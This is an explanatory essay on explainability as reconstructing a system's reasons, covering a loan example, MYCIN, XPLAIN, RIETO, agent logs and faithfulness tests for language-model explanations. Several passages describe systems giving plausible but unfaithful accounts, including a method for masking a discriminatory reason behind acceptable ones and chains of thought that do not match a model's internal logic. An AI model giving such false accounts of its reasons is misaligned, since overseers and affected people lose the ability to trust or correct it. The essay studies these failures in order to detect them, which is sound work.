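# Explainability as the Ability to Reconstruct the Reasons for a System's Behaviour, and Its Relation to Trust

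## What it means for a system to reconstruct its reasons

Regulators, engineers and users increasingly ask for computer systems to be explainable, especially artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose decisions affect people's lives. On one working definition, a system is explainable if, after it has acted, it is possible to reconstruct the reasons that produced its behaviour.

No standard defines explainability as the ability to reconstruct a system's reasons. The verb "reconstruct" is more common in auditing. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, uses it for traceability, the ability to go back over a decision-making process for oversight. The nearest official definition is in ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the two international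 bodies that set standards for information technology. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets "a given human audience" comprehend "the reasons for the system's behaviour". ISO/IEC also acknowledge that the field uses terms inconsistently, with "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" all used for much the same thing.

People connect explainability with trust because anyone who depends on a system wants grounds to expect that it will behave well in future, and the reasons for its past behaviour seem to provide them. ISO/IEC accordingly treat evaluating trustworthiness as the overarching goal of explainability. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) goes further, claiming that autonomous agents must be able to explain their decisions before humans will trust them.

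### A refused loan

Molina (2026), in *What is an intelligent system?*, gives the example of a bank's system that refuses an applicant a loan. The applicant's debt level is 65%, above the bank's limit of 40%, and their monthly income is below the bank's threshold of 2,000 euros. Together these imply a high risk of default. Molina adds that the system would have approved the loan if the debt level had been 35%. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened under other conditions.

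Getting from the bare refusal to that account requires a record or other evidence of what happened, a way to select what mattered, and a form that the person asking can understand.

The most direct evidence is a trace, a stored record of the steps the system took to reach its output. If the bank's program works by rules, it can log each comparison as it makes it, for example, that the applicant's debt of 65% exceeds the 40% limit. Without a log, an analyst may still find evidence by submitting the same application with a lower debt figure to see whether the answer changes, or by examining the numbers inside the system. General knowledge of why banks refuse loans does not count as evidence, because a loan officer who has never seen the system could use it to write a sensible paragraph about this applicant's debt without reconstructing the system's reasons.

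Explaining a decision takes more than a complete log, which would also hold the applicant's name, the time of day and every rule that the program tried and dropped. Someone has to pick out the entries that made the difference, and this depends on the exact rule as well as the facts. Suppose the program refuses a loan when debt is over 40% *and* income is under 2,000 euros. Then Molina's counterfactual holds, because cutting the debt to 35% would get the loan approved even on the same low income. If the rule used *or* instead, the program would still refuse the loan on the same facts, but it would refuse again after the applicant cut the debt to 35%, because of the low income. Telling the applicant "Your debt was too high" would therefore be bad advice under the *or* rule, although it is a fair summary of the *and* rule.

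The form of an explanation depends on who is asking. The applicant wants to know what to change, an engineer wants to know whether the program compared the right numbers, and a regulator wants to know whether the bank broke the law. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the details or reasons that make a decision clear may differ from person to person. Sometimes the law determines part of what must be explained. The telecoms company Orange notes in an article on explainability that US banks have to give a reason when they refuse credit.

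### Operative and justifying reasons

The word "reason" has two senses, and a consideration can be a reason in one sense without being a reason in the other. An operative reason is a consideration that affected what the system did, while a justifying reason is one that supports the output, whether or not it helped produce it.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human action. They separate normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which a person acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks. The tax may help to reduce child obesity, which favours it whatever the government's motive. But the government may have introduced it because a few ministers own stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. Reducing obesity would then be a normative reason for the tax, but not the government's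 motivating reason.

An operative reason can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. His belief is false and doesn't justify the killing, but it does explain it. Similarly, if a clerk enters an applicant's debt level as 65% when it is really 15%, the loan system's operative reason for refusing the loan is the wrong number in the file, even though the bank has no good reason to refuse on debt.

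Philosophers have disputed what makes a reason the one that somebody acted on. In the early 1960s, many were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute, credits Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" with overturning that consensus.

For Davidson, a reason consists of an attitude in favour of actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise will help, and exercise, but do so only because he enjoys the company at the gym. Davidson proposes that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight only if that want and the belief cause him to exercise. Speaks (2004) observes in the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* that the main argument for this causal claim is the lack of any real alternative. Wanting to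 lose weight would make the man's exercise intelligible, or fit it into a familiar pattern, even if it had nothing to do with why he exercised, so neither is enough to make it his reason.

The causal view is dominant, but another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival view, on which we explain an action by showing how the agent's normative reasons made it intelligible in the agent's own eyes. Davidson himself saw that causation is not sufficient. Speaks quotes his later case of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it, and this thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused this, but he did not choose to let go. So a want and belief have to cause the action "in the right way", and it is hard to say what that way is.

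A loan system has no wants, but Davidson's account still applies to it in a narrower form. A consideration is the reason for an output only if it made a difference to that output. Davidson's climber example also applies. Suppose the debt figure has one digit too many for its field, the program crashes, and the bank's software treats every crash as a refusal. The debt figure caused the refusal, but not through any judgement about debt.

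*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (Dominik and Drechsler, 2026) gives the standard test for whether a factor made a difference: a cause is something without which the effect would not have occurred. The test goes back to David Hume, and David Lewis later formalised it. If it is applied to the *or* rule one factor at a time, neither the debt nor the low income passes, since each is enough for a refusal without the other. It would be absurd to conclude that the system refused for no reason, so the sensible reading is that a factor can be operative as one of several that would each have been enough for the refusal.

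### A true justification that is a false explanation

Suppose instead that the bank has trained the system on past decisions, and the system now refuses everyone from a certain postcode, whatever else is in their file. The applicant lives there and also has a debt level of 65%. The bank sends a letter explaining that it refused the application because the applicant's debt exceeds its limit of 40%.

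The letter gives a valid justification for the refusal, since the debt is 65%, the limit is 40%, and a careful loan officer would have refused too. But it is false as an explanation, because the system would have refused the same person with no debt at all. An applicant who pays off the debt and tries again will be refused again, and a regulator who reads only the letters will never learn that the bank turns people away because of their address.

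Orange compares a misleading explanation to a nightclub bouncer blaming a guest's clothes to hide a discriminatory reason for refusing entry. It cites work by Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan on how to do the same with an algorithm, by building a second model that reaches the same conclusion for acceptable reasons and presenting those reasons instead of the real ones.

The letter may satisfy the ISO/IEC definition. In a 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale from a justification. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that affected the decision process, while a justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision", whether or not it affected the process. The draft counts both as reasons, so on that reading a bank that can produce only letters like this one still has an explainable system. Yet one of the draft's objectives is "ensuring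 that a decision was taken for the right reasons", and justifications cannot serve that objective. The working definition is stricter and accepts only operative reasons, because it requires the reasons for what the system did.

Justifications are still useful. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) defines a justification as showing why the user should accept a decision, without assuming any link to how the system reached it. Someone who only wants to know whether this one refusal was sound can check the debt against the limit, but they can't use that check to predict what the system will do with the next applicant.

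### Who does the explaining

Policy papers often quote the definition of explainability in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). The standard defines it as an AI system's ability to express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that humans can understand. ITI, the technology industry's trade association, repeats this definition in its *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* (2022) and adds that the aim is to answer why the system made its decision, without arguing that the decision was the best one. The definition concerns operative reasons, since a factor that influences a result makes a difference to it. But factors alone don't fully give the reasons, because they leave out how the factors combine. A bar chart showing debt and income as the two most influential factors would seem to satisfy the standard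 without showing whether the rule joined them with *and* or *or*.

The standard also has the system itself do the expressing. So does "explainable agency", the term that Langley and colleagues introduced in 2017. Their example is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission with little or no interaction, then goes through a debriefing in which it summarises its actions and answers a supervisor's questions. For this, they argue, it needs:

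- concepts and notations that can describe its choices and criteria in terms people understand;
- an episodic memory, meaning a store of the options it considered, what it did, and why it preferred one option to another;
- a way to find the relevant part of that memory when a question comes in, and to report it.

These closely match the form, the evidence and the selection in the loan case, except that here they are all parts of the agent. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, later summarised the idea as a system that can "provide, on request, the reasons for its activities".

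Other writers do not specify who or what must provide the explanation. The software architecture site arc42 reproduces a 2021 definition by Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, under which a system is explainable if some entity can give a particular addressee information that enables them to understand some aspect of the system in a particular context. That entity could be the system itself or an engineer with access to its logs.

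The working definition covers both cases because it requires only that reconstruction be possible, whoever carries it out. A loan system that produces no explanations can therefore qualify if an analyst can work out why it refused an application. Langley takes a narrower view, rejecting plausible after-the-fact rationalisations for systems whose decision procedures are not interpretable. Langley accepts only genuine insight into why the agent acted, and holds that this rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets. The demand for genuine reasons seems right, but whether anyone can recover an opaque system's reasons is a question for experiments. A definition that excludes such systems in advance leaves out most of the systems that people now argue about. Langley's restriction does have an advantage, because an agent that stores its reasons as it decides leaves much less to guesswork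 later.

A system's own account of its behaviour is not necessarily better than a third party's. Dominik and Drechsler hold that understanding does more for trust when the explanation comes from the system itself, but their method derives explanations from structured descriptions of how a system is supposed to behave. When asked why adding 5 and 10 gives 15, the system replies that addition computes a+b, and 5+10 is 15. Because this reply comes from the specification, it would be word for word the same if the implementation had looked the answer up in a table. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Davidson imagines someone who poisons Charles to spare him pain, but who also wants Charles out of the way and may be mistaken about which motive led to the act.

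### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states the reasons that produced the system's behaviour, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces its reader. The bank's letter about debt is highly plausible but not at all faithful, because the decision was based on the postcode. A printout of the calculation would be faithful, but most applicants would not understand it.

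Definitions of faithfulness vary a little. Rosenfeld and Richardson measure it by how similar the logic in the explanation is to the logic of the algorithm. Molina, who prefers the word "fidelity", defines it as how precisely an explanation describes the mechanisms the system actually used. Molina adds that users can judge whether they understand an explanation, but a developer who knows the internal processes has to check its fidelity. The applicant therefore cannot tell whether the explanation in the letter is faithful.

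An explanation can match every decision the system made without being faithful. The ISO/IEC draft has a separate term, behavioural accuracy, for how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions. If every past applicant from the bad postcode also had debt over 40%, and nobody else did, the debt rule would reproduce every decision in the bank's files and still be the wrong explanation. Separating the two rules requires testing a case that is not in the files, such as an applicant from that postcode with no debt. Researchers' measures of faithfulness mostly build on this idea.

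The risk of a plausible but unfaithful account is greatest with a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the output by a different process from the one that produced the output. Every reconstruction happens after the event, but reading the steps from a trace is not post-hoc in this sense, while using a separate program to guess at them is.

### Weights, activations and written reasoning

A person can read both the *and* rule and the *or* rule. ISO/IEC 22989 uses the term symbolic AI for systems that work by explicit rules like these. One such system was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Most of today's prominent systems are neural networks. A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by factors called weights, adds up the products, applies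 a simple function and passes the results on. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error in the output. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a particular input, so in a loan network the activations change from one applicant to the next while the weights stay the same. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. To write, it picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs again. A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer, usually in the form of step-by-step reasoning.

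The bank could save every weight and activation behind a refusal, but this complete record would contain only numbers, not a stated reason such as "debt too high". An analyst would have to infer the reasons from the numbers. ISO/IEC remark in the draft that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually an intelligible way to represent a system's criteria. A chain of thought is much easier to read and looks more like a trace, but Molina points out that a language model can write a comprehensible one that does not match its internal logic.

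## Systems that store the steps of their reasoning

MYCIN could explain itself because it kept its reasoning in a form that people could read. Stanford researchers built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on identifying and treating infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules collected from experts. One rule was that if an organism was round and gram-negative (the result of a staining test), it was probably Neisseria. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could achieve the goal, made each unknown condition in them a new goal, and asked the physician for facts along the way.

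A program that works like this can keep a trace with little extra effort. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe MYCIN's trace, which they call the history tree, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node holds a goal and the questions and rules that MYCIN used to pursue it. If a rule failed, the node also records why.

### Climbing and descending the tree

Scott and colleagues print a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. In MYCIN's tree of goals, the goal above this question is to find the organism's category, and the goal above that is to find the organism's identity.

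If the physician types WHY instead of answering, MYCIN moves one step up the tree. It replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037, listing the conditions it has already established separately from the one it still has to check. It has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up another step to Rule 003, which uses the category to identify the organism.

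The HOW command moves down the tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave evidence of 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". When the physician asks how it established the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

These commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project's work on explanation, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that physicians could use it too if the rule appeared in English. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW and the history tree.

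MYCIN's explanations were about as faithful as explanations get, because it printed the same rules it ran. The programmers wrote the rules in a language of 60 basic elements, each with a template for turning it into English, so editing a rule also changed its explanation. But the explanation routines relied on hand-coded knowledge of how the interpreter, the part of the program that decided which rules to try and when, worked, rather than reading its code. A change to the interpreter could therefore have made some explanations wrong without anyone noticing.

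MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have led to that conclusion and found only Rule 033. That rule requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already recorded this one as rod-shaped, so it had never tried the rule. MYCIN needed its rules as well as the record of the run to give this answer, because a log of actions would have no entry for a rule that was never tried.

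### Adding up uncertain evidence

Most of MYCIN's rules were uncertain, so each carried a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conclusion follows if the conditions definitely hold. When two pieces of evidence supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as *x* + *y* × (1 − *x*). Factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second piece of evidence removes 40% of the remaining doubt, so the total rises towards 1 but never passes it. The order does not affect the total, since 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) is also 0.76.

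When a user asked MYCIN how it had concluded that an organism was E. coli, it printed the running totals in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows how strong each piece of evidence was, calculated by working backwards from those totals through the formula.

| Evidence for E. coli | Running total | Strength of this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The physician's own answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |
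| Rule 021 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Rule 084 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Rule 003 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

Someone who saw only the running totals could easily misjudge the rules. Rule 003 supplied much stronger evidence than Rule 021, but it raised the total by only slightly more (0.19 compared with 0.17) because it came last, when there was less doubt left to remove.

The numbers are also hard to interpret as probabilities. In the same consultation, MYCIN identified the organism as E. coli with a factor of 0.74 and as bacteroides with 0.7, which add up to more than 1. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* says that the factors in many rules combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. A factor of 0.4 could therefore mean "fairly likely" or "less likely, but dangerous to miss", and the trace doesn't show which.

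### Why a rule is a good rule

Clancey came across this and other gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule kept MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight. A student who asked why could get only the rule itself. The drug collects in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had put this reason into the program, because MYCIN could give the right advice without it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that three months after joining the project in 1975, he wrote an essay about why this rule was so hard to understand.

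The trace also leaves out what each part of a rule is for. One MYCIN rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, so checking the age first saves MYCIN from asking a pointless question, but the age condition looks like medical evidence.

The order of MYCIN's questions has the same problem. Rule 543, which concerns patients on steroids, checks that the infection is meningitis before checking that it is bacterial. The rule's author chose that order, but the reason for it isn't in the program. The order of the rules themselves had no medical reason, since MYCIN tried them in the order people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule, number 535, was entered earlier. The history tree records deliberate and accidental orders in the same way.

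Asking the experts afterwards does not reliably supply the missing reasons. Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. They may also offer a reason that is memorable but false. For example, medical students learned that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biological research has discredited that explanation, although the sign is still useful.

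Whether this is a failure of reconstruction depends on what needs explaining. If MYCIN does not prescribe tetracycline to a six-year-old, the operative reasons are the child's age and the rule. Tooth damage played no part in the computation, so adding it would not make the account of that run more faithful. But if someone asks why MYCIN has the rule, the answer is its author's reasoning, which the trace of a run cannot contain. Clancey later made more modest claims for such justifications. In the 1993 notes, he calls them design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove that it is correct.

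### Keeping a record of the design

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares a program of this kind to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder. Swartout had worked on a program that advised physicians on digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is close to its useful one. The program could describe its own code in English. When asked how it checked a patient's calcium, it answered that if the level was above 10, it set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to the reasons for reduction.

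This was accurate, but it mixed medicine with bookkeeping and gave no reason for reducing the dose. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program and asked Swartout their questions. When one asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to the drug.

To solve this, Swartout had another program write the advisor and record how it did so. This automatic programmer, part of a system called XPLAIN, started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller and smaller steps. It drew on a model of medical causes and effects, and on general principles about what to do. Under one principle, the advisor should reduce the dose if the patient has a finding that, together with the drug, makes a dangerous change more likely.

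To apply this principle, the automatic programmer searched the causal model for findings that fit and found two, high calcium and low potassium. Each can make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis has the same effect, and the combination can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. The programmer then wrote a check for each finding and saved the chain of causes that had led to it.

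When the finished advisor asked for the patient's potassium level and the physician typed "why?", XPLAIN looked up the saved chain and translated it into English. When the advisor next asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter explanation that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN's justifications cite the causal facts that led the automatic programmer to write the code, so they are more than plausible accounts of it. If someone deleted the link between calcium and the heart's rhythm and ran the automatic programmer again, both the calcium check and its explanation should disappear. Human programmers can instead store an explanation as ready-made text beside each piece of code, but Swartout points out that either can then change without the other.

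XPLAIN still recorded no reason for some parts of the program. It prompted the developer for any numerical weight the program needed, so a physician who wondered why the dose should fall by a quarter rather than a fifth would presumably have got no justification. The method also works only for programs that an automatic programmer can derive from stated principles, and few programs are produced that way.

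### Explanations from a separate problem-solver

MYCIN and XPLAIN both tie the explanation closely to what the program or its designer did. This is a drawback because steps that suit a computer may not suit a reader. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020) add in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* that trace-based explanations typically took no account of the user's context.

In papers from 1989 and 1992, Michael Wick and William Thompson proposed tying explanations less closely to the system's reasoning. They called their approach "reconstructive explanation", although it does not always recover the reasons that produced the system's behaviour. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the system followed, from the line of explanation, which a separate problem-solver builds afterwards. The second problem-solver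 looks for plausible connections between some elements of the original reasoning, drawing on other knowledge where needed.

Wick models this on human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from other memories, such as what they read in a textbook. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good. It also lets engineers design the reasoning to perform well without worrying about how it will read as an explanation. If the system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer can substitute one that is easier to follow. But then the user learns a strategy that the system didn't use, and may expect the system to follow it next time.

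The amount of freedom can vary. Wick and Thompson's own system, REX, let its users set how closely the explanation followed the trace. *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a program whose explanations are completely independent of the trace. RIETO explains plans for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal while a tool cuts it to shape. A plan specifies the sequence of cuts and the tool and speed for each, and the user can click on any value and ask why it is there.

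RIETO answers by searching a store of rules collected from textbooks and experts. It finds rules about the value in question, narrows them to those whose conditions fit the job, and then to those whose recommendations agree with the plan. If several remain, it chooses the most specific. In a sample session, the user asks why a cutting insert has size 15. RIETO presents a rule that recommends a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section and, on request, names the textbook the rule came from.

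RIETO does not use any information about how the plan was produced. It can explain a plan that a person wrote, and it would give the same explanation for an identical plan from a computer. It can therefore identify the operative reasons only by luck. In the case of the bank whose system refuses everyone from one postcode, RIETO's method would produce the misleading letter about debt, because the debt rule is about refusals, its condition fits the applicant, and its recommendation agrees with the decision.

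Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user. They accept that developers need an explanation based on the trace to check that the system works as intended, but they argue that the end user mainly needs to know whether the solution is good. RIETO can concentrate on one value at a time and use everything in the knowledge base, whereas the planner may have ignored relevant knowledge to finish at all. They think it reasonable to assume that the solution RIETO's arguments support will be better than the planner's, but do not test this.

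Their defence works for a user who wants a second opinion on one plan, because RIETO does not approve every plan it receives. If all the applicable rules recommend a different value, it reports that it cannot justify the plan and lists those rules. But its explanations help the user predict the planner's next plan no better than the letter about debt helps predict the bank's next decision.

### Agents with stored beliefs and goals

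Another way to get readable explanations is to have the system reason in terms that people already use. Designers of belief-desire-intention agents give a program an explicit list of goals and of beliefs about its situation, which it consults to choose plans. A delivery robot might store the goal of reaching a ward and the belief that the lift is out of order, and so take the ramp. It can then explain its choice by citing both. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, reports an argument that people naturally use these concepts to explain their own behaviour, and that "valuing", or what the agent prefers, should be included with them.

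This is close to Davidson's account, in which a want and a belief together explain an action if they cause it. It is hard to establish whether a particular want caused a person's action, but an engineer can check whether the step that selected the robot's ramp read the entry about the lift.

Real machines rarely consist of one such agent. Winikoff imagines a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. An investigator asks why it didn't stop, and the system replies that there was a car close behind and it could not manoeuvre any other way. The investigator asks about the second part of that answer and eventually learns that the car prioritised avoiding the vehicles around it because its image-processing component had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human.

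To make such an inquiry possible, Winikoff proposes giving each component its own explainer and "black box", a recorder like those in aircraft. A rule-based component would record the information it was treating as true when it selected a rule. A single interface would pass the investigator's questions to the right explainer. Winikoff also points to a 2022 draft open standard for an "ethical black box" in social robots.

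Winikoff acknowledges that this proposal leaves several problems unsolved. A full record may be too large to store, although some existing tools save only enough to let an engineer rewind a program to any earlier point. Investigators need to know that nobody has altered the record, which might require separate hardware or encryption. Several components may share responsibility for a decision. To explain why the car did *not* do something, the explainer needs either a record of the options the car passed over or the ability to run the relevant component again.

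The image-processing component is the hardest to explain. Its recorder could show that it did not classify the pedestrian as human, which explains what the rest of the car did next, but the record would not show why the component made that mistake. Winikoff suggests presenting the component with the same image again, along with altered versions, which means running an experiment instead of reading the trace.

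### Certificates from a solver

Reruns can also explain the decisions of planning software. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) applies them to software that schedules satellite photographs of the Earth. The software chooses which image requests to accept, within constraints such as storage space and the times when a satellite can send data to a ground station. Khan wants each explanation of a rejected request to cite only constraints that were necessary to block it.

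The method starts by forcing the rejected request into the schedule. If a valid schedule still exists, the constraints did not rule the request out, and the explanation lists the other requests it would displace and the value that would be lost. If no valid schedule exists, the method removes the remaining constraints one at a time, putting a constraint back only if removing it makes the schedule possible. This leaves a small set of constraints that together block the request, but would not block it if any one were missing. Khan calls the set a certificate because anyone with the model can check it.

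Khan tested this on ten requests and three satellites, with a single ground station in Svalbard. Two satellites never came within range of the station. The third did, but it had 1.6 gigabytes of free storage and each request needed 1.8. Seven requests were impossible to schedule, and their certificates listed 15 constraints in total, all of which passed the checks. Khan then made the change each certificate pointed to, such as adding storage, and reran the solver. All seven requests became possible.

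For comparison, Khan built a post-hoc explainer that inspected the finished schedule without using the solver. It analysed each imaging opportunity separately and reported the obstacles to the most promising one. In two of the seven cases, it reported a constraint that was not needed to block the request. In three others, the missing ground contact ruled out two satellites and the lack of storage ruled out the third, so fixing either problem would have been enough. The explainer reported only the missing ground contact, so the operator would not have learned from it that extra storage was an option.

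The perfect score on the 15 constraints is weak evidence because the algorithm guarantees it and Khan used the certificates as the standard for marking the other explainer wrong. The seven successful changes are stronger evidence, because running the solver again could have shown that they didn't work. But this was one small test designed to bring out such cases, and no satellite operators took part. Speed may also be a problem for big schedules. The seven certificates took under half a second, but a run with 200 requests took 14 minutes.

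A certificate can still mislead when more than one obstacle is sufficient by itself. Under the loan system's *or* rule, for example, either debt or income is enough for a refusal. If the method removes the debt limit first, the low income still blocks the loan, so the certificate lists only income. A better-paid job would not get the applicant the loan, however, because the debt would still block it. Khan's final step, running the solver with the suggested change, would detect this.

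### What the logs of AI agents preserve

Many of today's AI agents are language models connected to tools. The model reads a task and writes a request, for example to search a database or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats. That software can log the time, exact wording and result of every request, and the log can be as complete a record of *actions* as MYCIN's history tree.

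MYCIN's tree recorded the rules that connected one action to the next, such as the rule that made it ask whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. A language model's log can show that the model requested a file, but the request came from a computation over billions of numbers, and the log does not record the grounds for the choice. The log may include a chain of thought, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether that text gives the reasons that led to the request.

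Suppose a bank uses an agent of this kind, and its log shows that it opened an applicant's credit file, looked up the postcode and refused the loan. The log shows that the agent had the postcode, but not whether the postcode affected the decision. The debt figure in the credit file would support the refusal just as well.

Such a log can still rule out some explanations. If the agent never opened the applicant's payslips, and their contents appear nowhere else in the text it read, then nothing in them can have been its reason for refusing. If the bank has kept everything the model read and still has the same version of the model, an investigator can also test an explanation by going back to the step before the refusal, changing the postcode, and running the agent several times to see whether it still refuses.

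## How to test whether a stated reason was the real one

When a system has stored no trace, its explanation cannot be compared with a record. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true causes of a language model's behaviour are usually unknown, so nobody can check an explanation of it directly. Researchers instead work out what else should happen if the stated reason was the real one, then change something and see whether it happens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and considers their validity an open problem.

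### Removing or keeping the cited features

Some explanations list the parts of the input that mattered, such as certain words in a film review. Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for such explanations in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets. Both start from the probability the model assigned to its original answer.

To measure comprehensiveness, a researcher deletes the cited words, runs the model again and records how far that probability falls. A large fall suggests that the model needed those words. To measure sufficiency, the researcher deletes everything *except* the cited words. A small fall then suggests that those words were enough by themselves.

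Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a review being positive, and its stated reason is the word "superb". If the probability drops to 50% when that word is removed, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If the probability is still 85% when the input is only "superb", sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

A real reason can fail one of these tests. In the loan example, the applicant has too much debt and too little income, but the explanation might cite only the debt, and the test might "remove" the debt by replacing it with an acceptable figure.

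| Rule | Remove the high debt | Keep only the high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if debt is high *and* income is low | Approval, so the debt was necessary | Approval, so the debt was not enough |
| Refuse if debt is high *or* income is low | Refusal, so the debt was not necessary | Refusal, so the debt was enough |

The debt contributed to the refusal under both rules. But the explanation passes only the comprehensiveness test under the *and* rule, and only the sufficiency test under the *or* rule.

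Deleting words also produces odd inputs. A review cut down to one word resembles little that the model saw in training, so the probability may fall because the text is broken. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega point out this known problem with such tests in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). DeYoung and colleagues thought their measures were reasonable for comparing specific aspects of explanations, but said that measuring faithfulness needed more research.

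Neither measure applies directly to an explanation in ordinary sentences, which may contain words that never appeared in the input. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, addressed this by building a new input from the explanation. In one of their tasks, a model classifies whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. One text described people talking outside a building, and the statement was that they were having a chat before going in to work. The model's output was "neither", with the explanation that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when the researchers gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", its output was that the statement followed. The stated reason was therefore not enough to produce the original answer. The method relies on explanations that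 follow standard templates, and the team could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs for this task.

### Inserting a feature that changes the answer

Atanasova and colleagues' other test works on any written explanation. They insert a word into the input, look for cases where this changes the model's answer, and check whether the new explanation mentions the word.

In one case the text described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the statement was "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neither". When the researchers added "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable. But it explained the switch by writing that "a man is not a tall person", without mentioning the colour.

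The team tested small language models on three datasets. For the worst-scoring model on each, they could change the answer on 37–59% of the test items by inserting a word that the model's explanation then left out. They warn against reading this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The search can find only failures, and a longer one would probably find more. An inserted word may also work indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the sentence. An explanation that cites that part would then fail the test despite being correct. The team assumes this is rare but did not check.

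A model can also get a perfect score on the test by repeating its whole input as its explanation, since the explanation will then always mention the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) identify this flaw in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, and also note that the test counts a word as important only if it changes the model's answer. A word that moves the probability of an answer from 49% to 51% therefore counts as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

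Their alternative measures how much each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities. It adds up the sizes of the changes across all possible answers and halves the total, so a shift from 49% to 51% counts as 0.02 and one from 1% to 49% as 0.48. It then correlates the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentions the word. Repeating the whole input no longer earns a good score, because the explanation must also leave out words that made little difference. In one example, a text described a carriage pulled by four horses, and the statement was that the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a shift of 0.7, and the model explained that the horses were joyous, so they were not scrawny.

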